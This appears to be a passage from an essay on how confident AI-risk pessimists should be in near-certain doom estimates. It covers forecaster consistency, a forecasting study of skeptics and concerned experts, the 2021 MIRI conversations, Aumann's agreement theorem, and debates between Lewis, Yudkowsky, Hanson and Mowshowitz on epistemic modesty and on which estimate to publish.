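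A forecaster with an extreme estimate should expect it to change little, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A skeptic at 0.1% therefore can't give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher. Likewise, a pessimist at 98% can give at most a 10% chance to ever falling to 80% or below (0.02 ÷ 0.2), and at most a 4% chance to falling to 50% or below (0.02 ÷ 0.5).

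Estimates in this field have sometimes changed a lot. One participant halved an estimate of 60% in two months, and Yudkowsky remembers that his was about 50% in the early 2010s. A pessimist whose estimate has moved by tens of points should hesitate to say that it will almost certainly never fall by 18 points.

### How far the study applies to pessimists

Nobody in the study was near-certain of doom. The highest estimate was 65% at the start and 55% at the end, so the skeptics were resisting people who mostly thought catastrophe unlikely, not the case for 98%. Most of the skeptics were also generalist forecasters, whom a pessimist may not regard as peers on alignment. The colleagues whose dissent matters most to her, those at around 25%, would have been in the concerned group. The study is relevant mainly as an example of how discussion affects a very large disagreement. In odds, the concerned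 group's final median was about 208 times the skeptics', and the pessimist's odds are 147 times those of her colleague at 25%.

Readers of the online summary disagreed about how much the stalemate shows. A superforecaster who hadn't taken part argued that if careful people with good records spend many hours on a complicated argument and remain unpersuaded, the argument is probably weaker than its supporters think. One of the participants objected that the organizers had picked these superforecasters because they confidently disagreed, and another commenter said that their records came from geopolitical questions answered within months. One of the two specialists among the skeptics replied that the result was still some evidence, because people chosen for low estimates could have found holes in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points, but didn't. That seems right, though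 the same reasoning applies to the skeptics' arguments, which changed few minds in the concerned group.

Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the study's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover, since in most of his scenarios the economy grows and some people survive. The institute had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the two sides' medians were 1% and 32%. But neither question covers a permanent loss of control in which most people survive, which a near-certain doom estimate may include.

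The forecasts were unstable. Participants first spent about ten minutes estimating the chance of catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, and the concerned group's median was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the group's median was 17%.

### Yudkowsky's conversations with Ngo and others

A series of written conversations that MIRI hosted in late 2021 is more directly relevant to near-certain doom estimates, because a leading pessimist took part. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued first, on Discord, with Soares as moderator. Christiano, Shah, Karnofsky, Carl Shulman and others joined later, and MIRI published the transcripts almost unedited.

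Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of their debate on two concepts. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, then uses its greater ability to improve it further. Consequentialism here means choosing actions by predicting their results, as a chess program chooses moves. Yudkowsky thinks both concepts describe real systems well enough to support predictions about them. Ngo disagreed about both, for related reasons. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, he thought the concepts were mistaken, or at least much messier to apply to the real world than Yudkowsky believes.

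Ngo also made his own case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He notes that AI has met several of the field's grand challenges, such as chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. If this pattern continues, AI may do much useful work, perhaps including alignment research, before anyone builds the kind of general planner that Yudkowsky fears. Yudkowsky expects work as hard as alignment research to require that dangerous kind of planning.

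In the last conversation, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the two discussed why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its good behavior. According to MIRI's index of the series, Christiano and Yudkowsky had meanwhile moved on to near-term predictions. A few months later, they published their odds on the Mathematical Olympiad.

Any changes of mind were too small to produce agreement. In 2022 Yudkowsky was treating doom as virtually certain, and Ngo and Shah still thought his numbers were too high. By then a pessimist could hardly say that either of them had missed the argument, since Yudkowsky had explained it to them himself. The three were also arguing about much the same thing as the forecasters in the institute's study, namely how far to trust an abstract theory about systems that don't exist yet. Alignment researchers therefore disagree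 about this among themselves, not just with outsiders.

### Whether more discussion would help

In 2023 Soares argued that hashing out long-standing disagreements is of low value. He roughly estimated the hours he had already spent trying with particular people, including Christiano and Karnofsky, and doubted that more would achieve much. One reader thought these estimates showed how little concentrated time anyone had given to such an important dispute, and wondered whether newer researchers would be easier to reach.

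Soares may be right about how busy people should spend their time, but his argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that the moderates have simply missed something. If one good explanation would make Christiano nearly certain of doom, giving it to him would be among the most useful things a pessimist could do. Even if a disagreement is a waste of time to discuss, it can still be a good reason for both people to be less sure.

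Eight weeks may also be too short. *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* suggests that deep disagreements can take years to resolve. Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson was never really resolved, but Christiano's later writing on fast takeoff helped some people stop talking past each other. Karnofsky was at first skeptical of parts of MIRI's approach to alignment, but his views changed over several years. Such a slow change could mean that the arguments take a long time to absorb, or that new evidence arrived in the meantime.

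Researchers in other fields sometimes change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and found that about 34% reported some change in belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. But scientists in such projects can often run an experiment together, which is not yet possible with superintelligence.

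Narrow questions have been more successful at changing minds. Greenblatt, for example, expected to raise his risk estimate after a critic asked about a step he hadn't analyzed properly, which shows that moderates sometimes miss things.

### What the lack of agreement means for a 98% estimate

The debates show most directly that missed arguments explain less of the dissent than pessimists tend to assume, at least among people like Ngo and Shah. In the earlier calculation, five independent dissenters who would probably hold benign views even if doom were coming left the pessimist's credence at 96%, while five whose opinions depended more on the truth lowered it to 41%. Each long discussion in which an informed colleague understands her case and still disagrees is a reason to move from the first figure toward the second, though less far if the colleagues have influenced one another.

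Some defenders of the pessimists reply that once you have examined your opponents' reasons and found them weak, their continued disagreement gives you no further evidence. They admit that this works only if you have judged the reasons correctly. But if a colleague has heard all the arguments and still disagrees, that is evidence that you may have misjudged those reasons.

Alternatively, the two sides may have understood each other but differ in their starting points and in how far they trust long arguments. A concerned participant in the institute's study said that skeptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned list the things that must all go right for it to survive and multiply those. If there are five such steps and each is equally likely to go either way, the skeptics' method puts the probability of doom at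 about 3%, and the other method puts it at about 97%.

So a person who knows nothing about any of the steps can reach near-certainty just by choosing how to arrange them. Even someone who is 90% sure that the pessimists' arrangement is right gets only 87.5% (0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 3, before rounding). Even if both starting points are reasonable, as some philosophers would allow, that doesn't make both estimates accurate. A pessimist who accepts this explanation needs evidence that survival depends on many separate successes, and that her colleagues are wrong to think one or two would be enough.

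Rosenberg and colleagues also say the disagreement may have causes unrelated to the evidence. They noticed that the skeptics tended to meet deadlines and spend longer on each question, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group were more open to new experience. The superforecaster who commented on the study suspected that people in AI safety have more at stake, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Skeptics may have motives too. If temperament or loyalty accounts for part of a pessimist's 98% or her colleague's 25%, that part isn't evidence about doom. Neither can easily tell how large that part is, so both have a reason to be less confident.

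Finally, some people may be better at judging questions like this but unable to teach the skill through discussion. A chess master can see that a position is lost long before being able to prove it to a beginner. Discussion would then fail whether the pessimist or her colleague had the skill, so its failure would be little evidence about which of them is right. If whoever has the skill is right, she can keep her estimate at 95% only if she is about 96% sure that she has it (70 ÷ 73). Her feeling of seeing further can't justify that confidence, but successful forecasts on relevant questions might. Most of the institute's questions will have answers in 2030, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far anyone should then trust the more accurate group about 2100.

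## Epistemic modesty as a general rule, and which estimate to publish

According to a theorem from the 1970s, two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions could never end a debate in disagreement. Real people often do, but some writers conclude from the theorem that they should give up most of their disagreements. Critics call this position modest epistemology.

### Why ideal reasoners can't agree to disagree

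In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their credences in some claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other gain this common knowledge by telling each other their credences. The result holds even if they have quite different evidence and reveal none of it.

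The proof starts with a list of every situation that fits the pessimist and her colleague's common knowledge, including that she is at 98% and he is at 25%. Her private evidence narrows the list to one part, but she would be at 98% whichever part it was, because otherwise her 98% wouldn't be common knowledge. So the probability of doom across the whole list is 98%. The same reasoning from his side makes it 25%. A shared prior can't give the same list both probabilities, so they must fail at least one of the theorem's conditions.

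In Aumann's example, two people know nothing about how a coin is weighted, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and tells the other that the chance of heads on the next toss is 2/3. The other gets tails and says 1/3. Each can then work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, 1/3 could come from one toss or from four, so they would have to keep revising and announcing their figures until they agreed.

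People who update on each other's estimates can end up agreeing on a figure outside the range they started with. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* repeats an example from the software developer Hal Finney, in which two people each see a different one of two coins. Both coins show heads, so each person reports a 50% chance that both do. Each can then move to 100%, because the other would have reported 0% after seeing tails.

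Alignment researchers meet some of Aumann's conditions better than others. The best-known estimates are public, though people often misread which event they cover. *Are Disagreements Honest?*, by the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004), reviews later work and finds that most of the conditions can be loosened. People needn't be certain they have understood each other, but a small chance of misunderstanding can explain only a small gap, not one of 73 points. They may also have biases, as long as some part of the mind corrects for biases in the rest. Under the theory, neither person should be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below the one she herself has just given. Any pessimist can confidently predict that Paul Christiano's next estimate will be below hers, so unless their priors differ, at least one of them isn't making full use of the other's opinion.

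Aumann's theorem requires a common prior, and alignment researchers probably depart from that assumption most. Aumann noticed that people who respect each other still disagree about probabilities, which might be evidence that their priors differ. He didn't think this was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias.

Cowen and Hanson suspect that most persistent disagreement comes from people's prior belief that they reason better than others. For example, John thinks he reasons better than Mary, but admits he would have thought the opposite if he had been Mary. His education might be a reason to trust him more, but simply being John is not. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Because people criticize this bias in others while indulging it themselves, Cowen and Hanson call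 the resulting disagreements dishonest, even when everyone sincerely believes what they say. A pessimist can answer this charge if she would accept the same evidence of better judgment in a stranger's favor. Cowen and Hanson admit that they have no general recipe for disagreeing more honestly.

According to LessWrong's entry on modest epistemology, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson agree that ideal reasoners would converge. Hanson thinks irrational people still gain by moving toward each other's opinions, while Yudkowsky sees little reason to move toward an irrational person's opinion. Yudkowsky also points out that ideal reasoners never try to agree, but come to agree by following their evidence, which includes other people's opinions.

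### Lewis's case for counting oneself once

Lewis, who was working on catastrophic biological risks when he wrote his essay in 2017, defends a very strong form of modesty. He thinks your own conviction should almost always count for no more than one other peer's. His rule of thumb is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't.

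Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, two equally good judges, disagreeing about whether each of ten thousand trees is an oak. As in the thermometer argument, an outsider would do best to average their credences, so Adam and Beatrice should too. Adam may object that averaging ignores what he knows about the leaves. Lewis replies that Adam's credence already reflects that knowledge, so leaning back toward his own view after averaging would count it twice. This answers part of Kelly's complaint that the equal weight view ignores the original evidence, but it doesn't help if Adam and Beatrice have both misread the leaves in the same way.

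Lewis also imagines a group of ideal judges who all hold the correct credence. Overnight they lose some of their knowledge and reasoning ability, acquire various biases, and forget their earlier views. To recover the correct credence, they should look at what the least impaired among them now believe, and if those estimates vary widely, everyone should be very unsure. The best-informed people on AI risk give estimates from below 10% to above 95%.

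Lewis accepts that experts are often wrong, but he asks anyone who dismisses them, "How are you better?" Showing that economists forecast badly doesn't show that a critic with no forecasting record would do better. Someone with a new argument should publish it and see how much the experts change their views. MIRI's arguments haven't made informed readers such as Christiano and Rohin Shah nearly certain of doom, which by Lewis's test suggests that the arguments don't justify a 98% estimate.

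Mavericks are sometimes right. Lewis compares the better ones to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. When a good contrarian attacks a consensus, Lewis would become less confident in the consensus without adopting the contrarian's view. He grants that modest people would have been slow to recognize the horror of slavery, but thinks modesty more often protects people from waves of mistaken feeling. This is his impression, not a count of cases.

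### Yudkowsky on when experts deserve trust

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* appeared the same year. In its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he recalls writing that Japan's central bank was creating far too little money, a view he got from economics bloggers such as Scott Sumner. A friend asked how he could claim to know better than the bank's own experts.

His answer is about incentives. An investor who notices that Microsoft's shares are mispriced can make a fortune from trades that correct the price, so amateurs who think they have spotted such an error should distrust their own judgment. But nobody could make money by correcting the Bank of Japan, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, so the bank could keep making a mistake that outsiders could see. Soon after the conversation, a new governor began creating money on a huge scale, and an economy that had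 been shrinking grew by 2.3%.

Yudkowsky calls the example cherry-picked. He says the same friend had seen him endorse a theory of obesity that turned out badly wrong, and had won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster than he expected on certain measures.

In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warns that someone who finds broken institutions everywhere isn't telling broken ones from working ones. But he also thinks that finding the right side in an existing dispute between experts takes far less work than doing original research. He compares the first to picking the winner of a fifty-kilometer race from four runners, and the second to winning the race.

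Yudkowsky's main worry is that people can use modesty to avoid trusting any argument. If I trust my reasoning because I have tested it, a modest critic can reply that cranks trust theirs too, and that I should expect to be about as reliable as the average person who thinks he reasons well. Yudkowsky applies this rule to sleep. Dreamers rarely realize they are dreaming, so the rule implies that someone wide awake should think there is about a one in three chance he is asleep. That is absurd, because being awake gives him evidence a dreamer doesn't have.

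The example refutes a rule under which people must ignore everything specific about their own case, but Lewis's rule lets them count differences in knowledge and ability. A pessimist's sense that her judgment is better than Christiano's is also much less reliable than a person's sense of being awake. Yudkowsky himself doesn't recommend ignoring everyone. His colleague Anna Salamon once heard his reasons for a teaching exercise and still opposed it. He spent two months on it anyway, it failed, and he has since hesitated to disagree with her. He concludes in *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* that modesty and immodesty are both bad rules, because people who adopt either tend to overcorrect.

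### Evidence without obedience

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks defenders of modesty conflate two claims. He accepts the first, that other people's opinions are evidence. He rejects the second, that you may not depart far from expert opinion, or give your own view more weight than the experts', unless you can cite specific information they lack. He says peers who haven't yet explained their reasons should probably split the difference, but once they have, each should judge the other's reasoning. When you understand well enough why a clever person believes something, their belief can stop being evidence.

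One of his examples is about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later became known for his own AI forecasts, once asked Yudkowsky why he didn't move at all toward the smart people who expected AGI around 2050. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't consider them his epistemic peers. The median Summit respondent now expects AGI by 2033, so Yudkowsky was probably right not to move. This supports his judgment about timing but, like the Olympiad bet, is weaker evidence about how hard alignment is.

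Mowshowitz is clearly right about simple cases. If I discover that your thermometer is next to a radiator, I can ignore its reading. Similarly, if a colleague's 25% rests entirely on how friendly today's models seem, the pessimist can assess that evidence for herself, and his number adds little. But Lewis observes that people usually agree about which considerations matter and which way they point, and disagree about how much each should count. Ryan Greenblatt can explain why he expects AIs to do useful alignment work. He can't fully explain his judgment of how much this should lower the risk, but that judgment affects his number. The pessimist can therefore still learn something from his number after hearing his reasons.

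### A field with no consensus to defer to

Lewis's rule is hard to apply to doom estimates because the answer depends on which experts one chooses. The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave much lower figures than the Summit respondents, who answered a broader question. Lewis discusses a similar problem from the early 1940s, when explosives experts would probably have said that vastly more powerful explosives were not on the way, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said they were. A pessimist can compare superforecasters to the explosives experts. She may be right, but Lewis admits that people who choose between groups of experts this way start to rely on the kind of judgment they had hoped to avoid.

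A modest pessimist with an estimate of 98% would have had to lower it to about 80% even if she deferred only to the group most favorable to her view, the handful of MIRI respondents in Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey. However, MIRI's research leadership now gives a higher figure.

When capable camps disagree and nobody can tell which is better placed to judge, Lewis says that nobody should expect to succeed where equally able people have failed. He calls this a "counsel of despair". The argument counts equally against a doom estimate of 98% and one of 1%.

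Yudkowsky's approach makes it easier for the pessimist to keep her estimate. Nobody can profit from betting that an estimate of doom is too low, because nobody would be alive to collect. AI companies also reward people for building AI. She can therefore reasonably deny that the average opinion in her field is nearly as reliable as a share price. But MIRI depends on individual donations, and an institute whose donors fear AI has little to gain from finding that the danger is small. Bad incentives are also only a reason to trust the average less, and don't show that the right estimate is 98%. When Yudkowsky sided with the bloggers against the Bank of Japan, he had seen them make correct predictions, and the bank's change of policy soon tested their advice. A pessimist has no comparable test of what a superintelligence would do.

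Hanson has since adopted a position between the two. In *On Disagreement, Again*, he says that people with similar expertise may reject an apparent consensus only if they can identify something that especially distorts most people's judgment on the topic, such as being half asleep or strongly wanting to hold socially acceptable views. A few weak clues aren't enough. A pessimist might say that people can't bear to believe they will soon be killed. That may explain why some outsiders dismiss the danger, but it doesn't explain well why colleagues openly put the chance at 25% or 35%. Hanson also warns that some people are especially attracted to unpopular views, which a moderate could say of the pessimists.

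### By her own lights, and all things considered

srconstantin (2017), in *The Right to Be Wrong*, a response to the exchange between Yudkowsky, Hanson and Mowshowitz, complains that it confuses different kinds of "should". What a researcher should believe is one question, and what she should investigate or tell other people may be another. Lewis deals with part of this by giving each person two credences.

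A person's credence by their own lights is the probability they assign based on the arguments and evidence, before counting what peers think. It should already include doubts about their own model. Their credence all things considered also includes peers' opinions. The pessimist might put doom at 98% by her own lights, but at 62% after taking her colleague's view into account. Lewis thinks the first figure is usually more helpful to publish, because others can then do the averaging themselves.

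If three researchers judge the evidence for themselves and estimate the probability of doom at 98%, 30% and 10%, their average is 46%. If they all adopt that average and publish only that, a later reader sees three experts who agree exactly. Had they each reached 46% separately, the reader could fairly conclude that the evidence points to a figure near 46%, but their own estimates were all more than 15 points away from it. The reader also can't tell that one of them has a case for near-certainty that might be worth hearing.

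The average itself also goes wrong if some researchers publish one kind of figure and some the other. Suppose the moderates publish 46% but the pessimist still publishes 98%:

(98 + 46 + 46) ÷ 3 ≈ 63%

Her opinion now has five-ninths of the weight instead of a third, because the moderates had already included it in their own figures. If the researcher at 10% were the only one who hadn't adjusted, the result would be 34%. In both cases, readers give the most weight to the researcher who adjusted least.

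The pessimist can count her own side twice if she averages her 98% with her colleague's published 25%. If he reached 25% by giving a fifth of the weight to pessimists at 98%, his own estimate before that adjustment was only about 7%. Averaging with 7% would bring her down to about 52%, rather than the 62% she gets from his published figure. Some of the moderate estimates in surveys may also come from people who have already adjusted for the pessimists' views.

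### What the published figures mean

Pessimists rarely say whether their estimates take other researchers' disagreement into account. Nate Soares, for example, doesn't specify this for his "at least 95%". Yampolskiy says his 99% represents the impossibility of control, which suggests that he based it on his own argument alone. Accounting for disagreement may hardly change Yudkowsky's estimate, since he seems to count few people as peers. Max Harms comes closest to drawing the distinction when he says he doesn't want outsiders simply to adopt MIRI's confidence. Moderates seldom say which kind of estimate they are giving either.

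A pessimist who says her 98% estimate already takes her colleagues' estimates into account must be giving almost no weight to those who estimate 25%, so she can't claim to treat them as peers.

She can honestly argue for 98% in public while acting on a lower figure, as long as she says she is doing this. Lewis thinks a field needs people who develop minority views and look for evidence that the majority is wrong, even if they accept that they are probably mistaken. He quotes Scott Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky trusted about Japan. Sumner argues for his own theories, but says an economist in his position who became dictator should carry out the policy most economists favor.

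Whether she can leave out the lower figure depends on her audience. A government that collects estimates from fifty researchers needs the one she reached before adjusting for other researchers' views, since it will combine the estimates itself. But someone who hears a single interview will assume that she would bet at 98%. If she would bet at 46%, she has misled that listener, though she could fix this by giving both numbers. Lewis also suspects that many people can't spend a career on a view they think is probably wrong, and that overconfidence may help some of them do their best work. That might be a reason for colleagues to tolerate a researcher's overconfidence, but it doesn't give the public a reason to adopt her number.

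If she lowered her estimate from 98% to 46%, much of her politics would stay the same. A 46% chance of catastrophe is an overwhelming reason to slow down, and people with much lower estimates also support slowing down. She would have more reason to save for retirement and to help with alignment work that is useful only if one of the benign models is right, since she would now give those models a combined probability of up to 54% instead of 2%.

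The biggest change would be in which gambles she is willing to take. Suppose a drastic measure, such as a blockade that risks a major war, would leave the total chance of catastrophe at 70% regardless of the starting risk. If she puts the starting risk at 98%, the measure lowers it by 28 points, but if she puts it at 46%, the measure raises it by 24. If she chooses such measures using the estimate based only on her own judgment, she stakes other people's lives on her being right and most of her colleagues being wrong.
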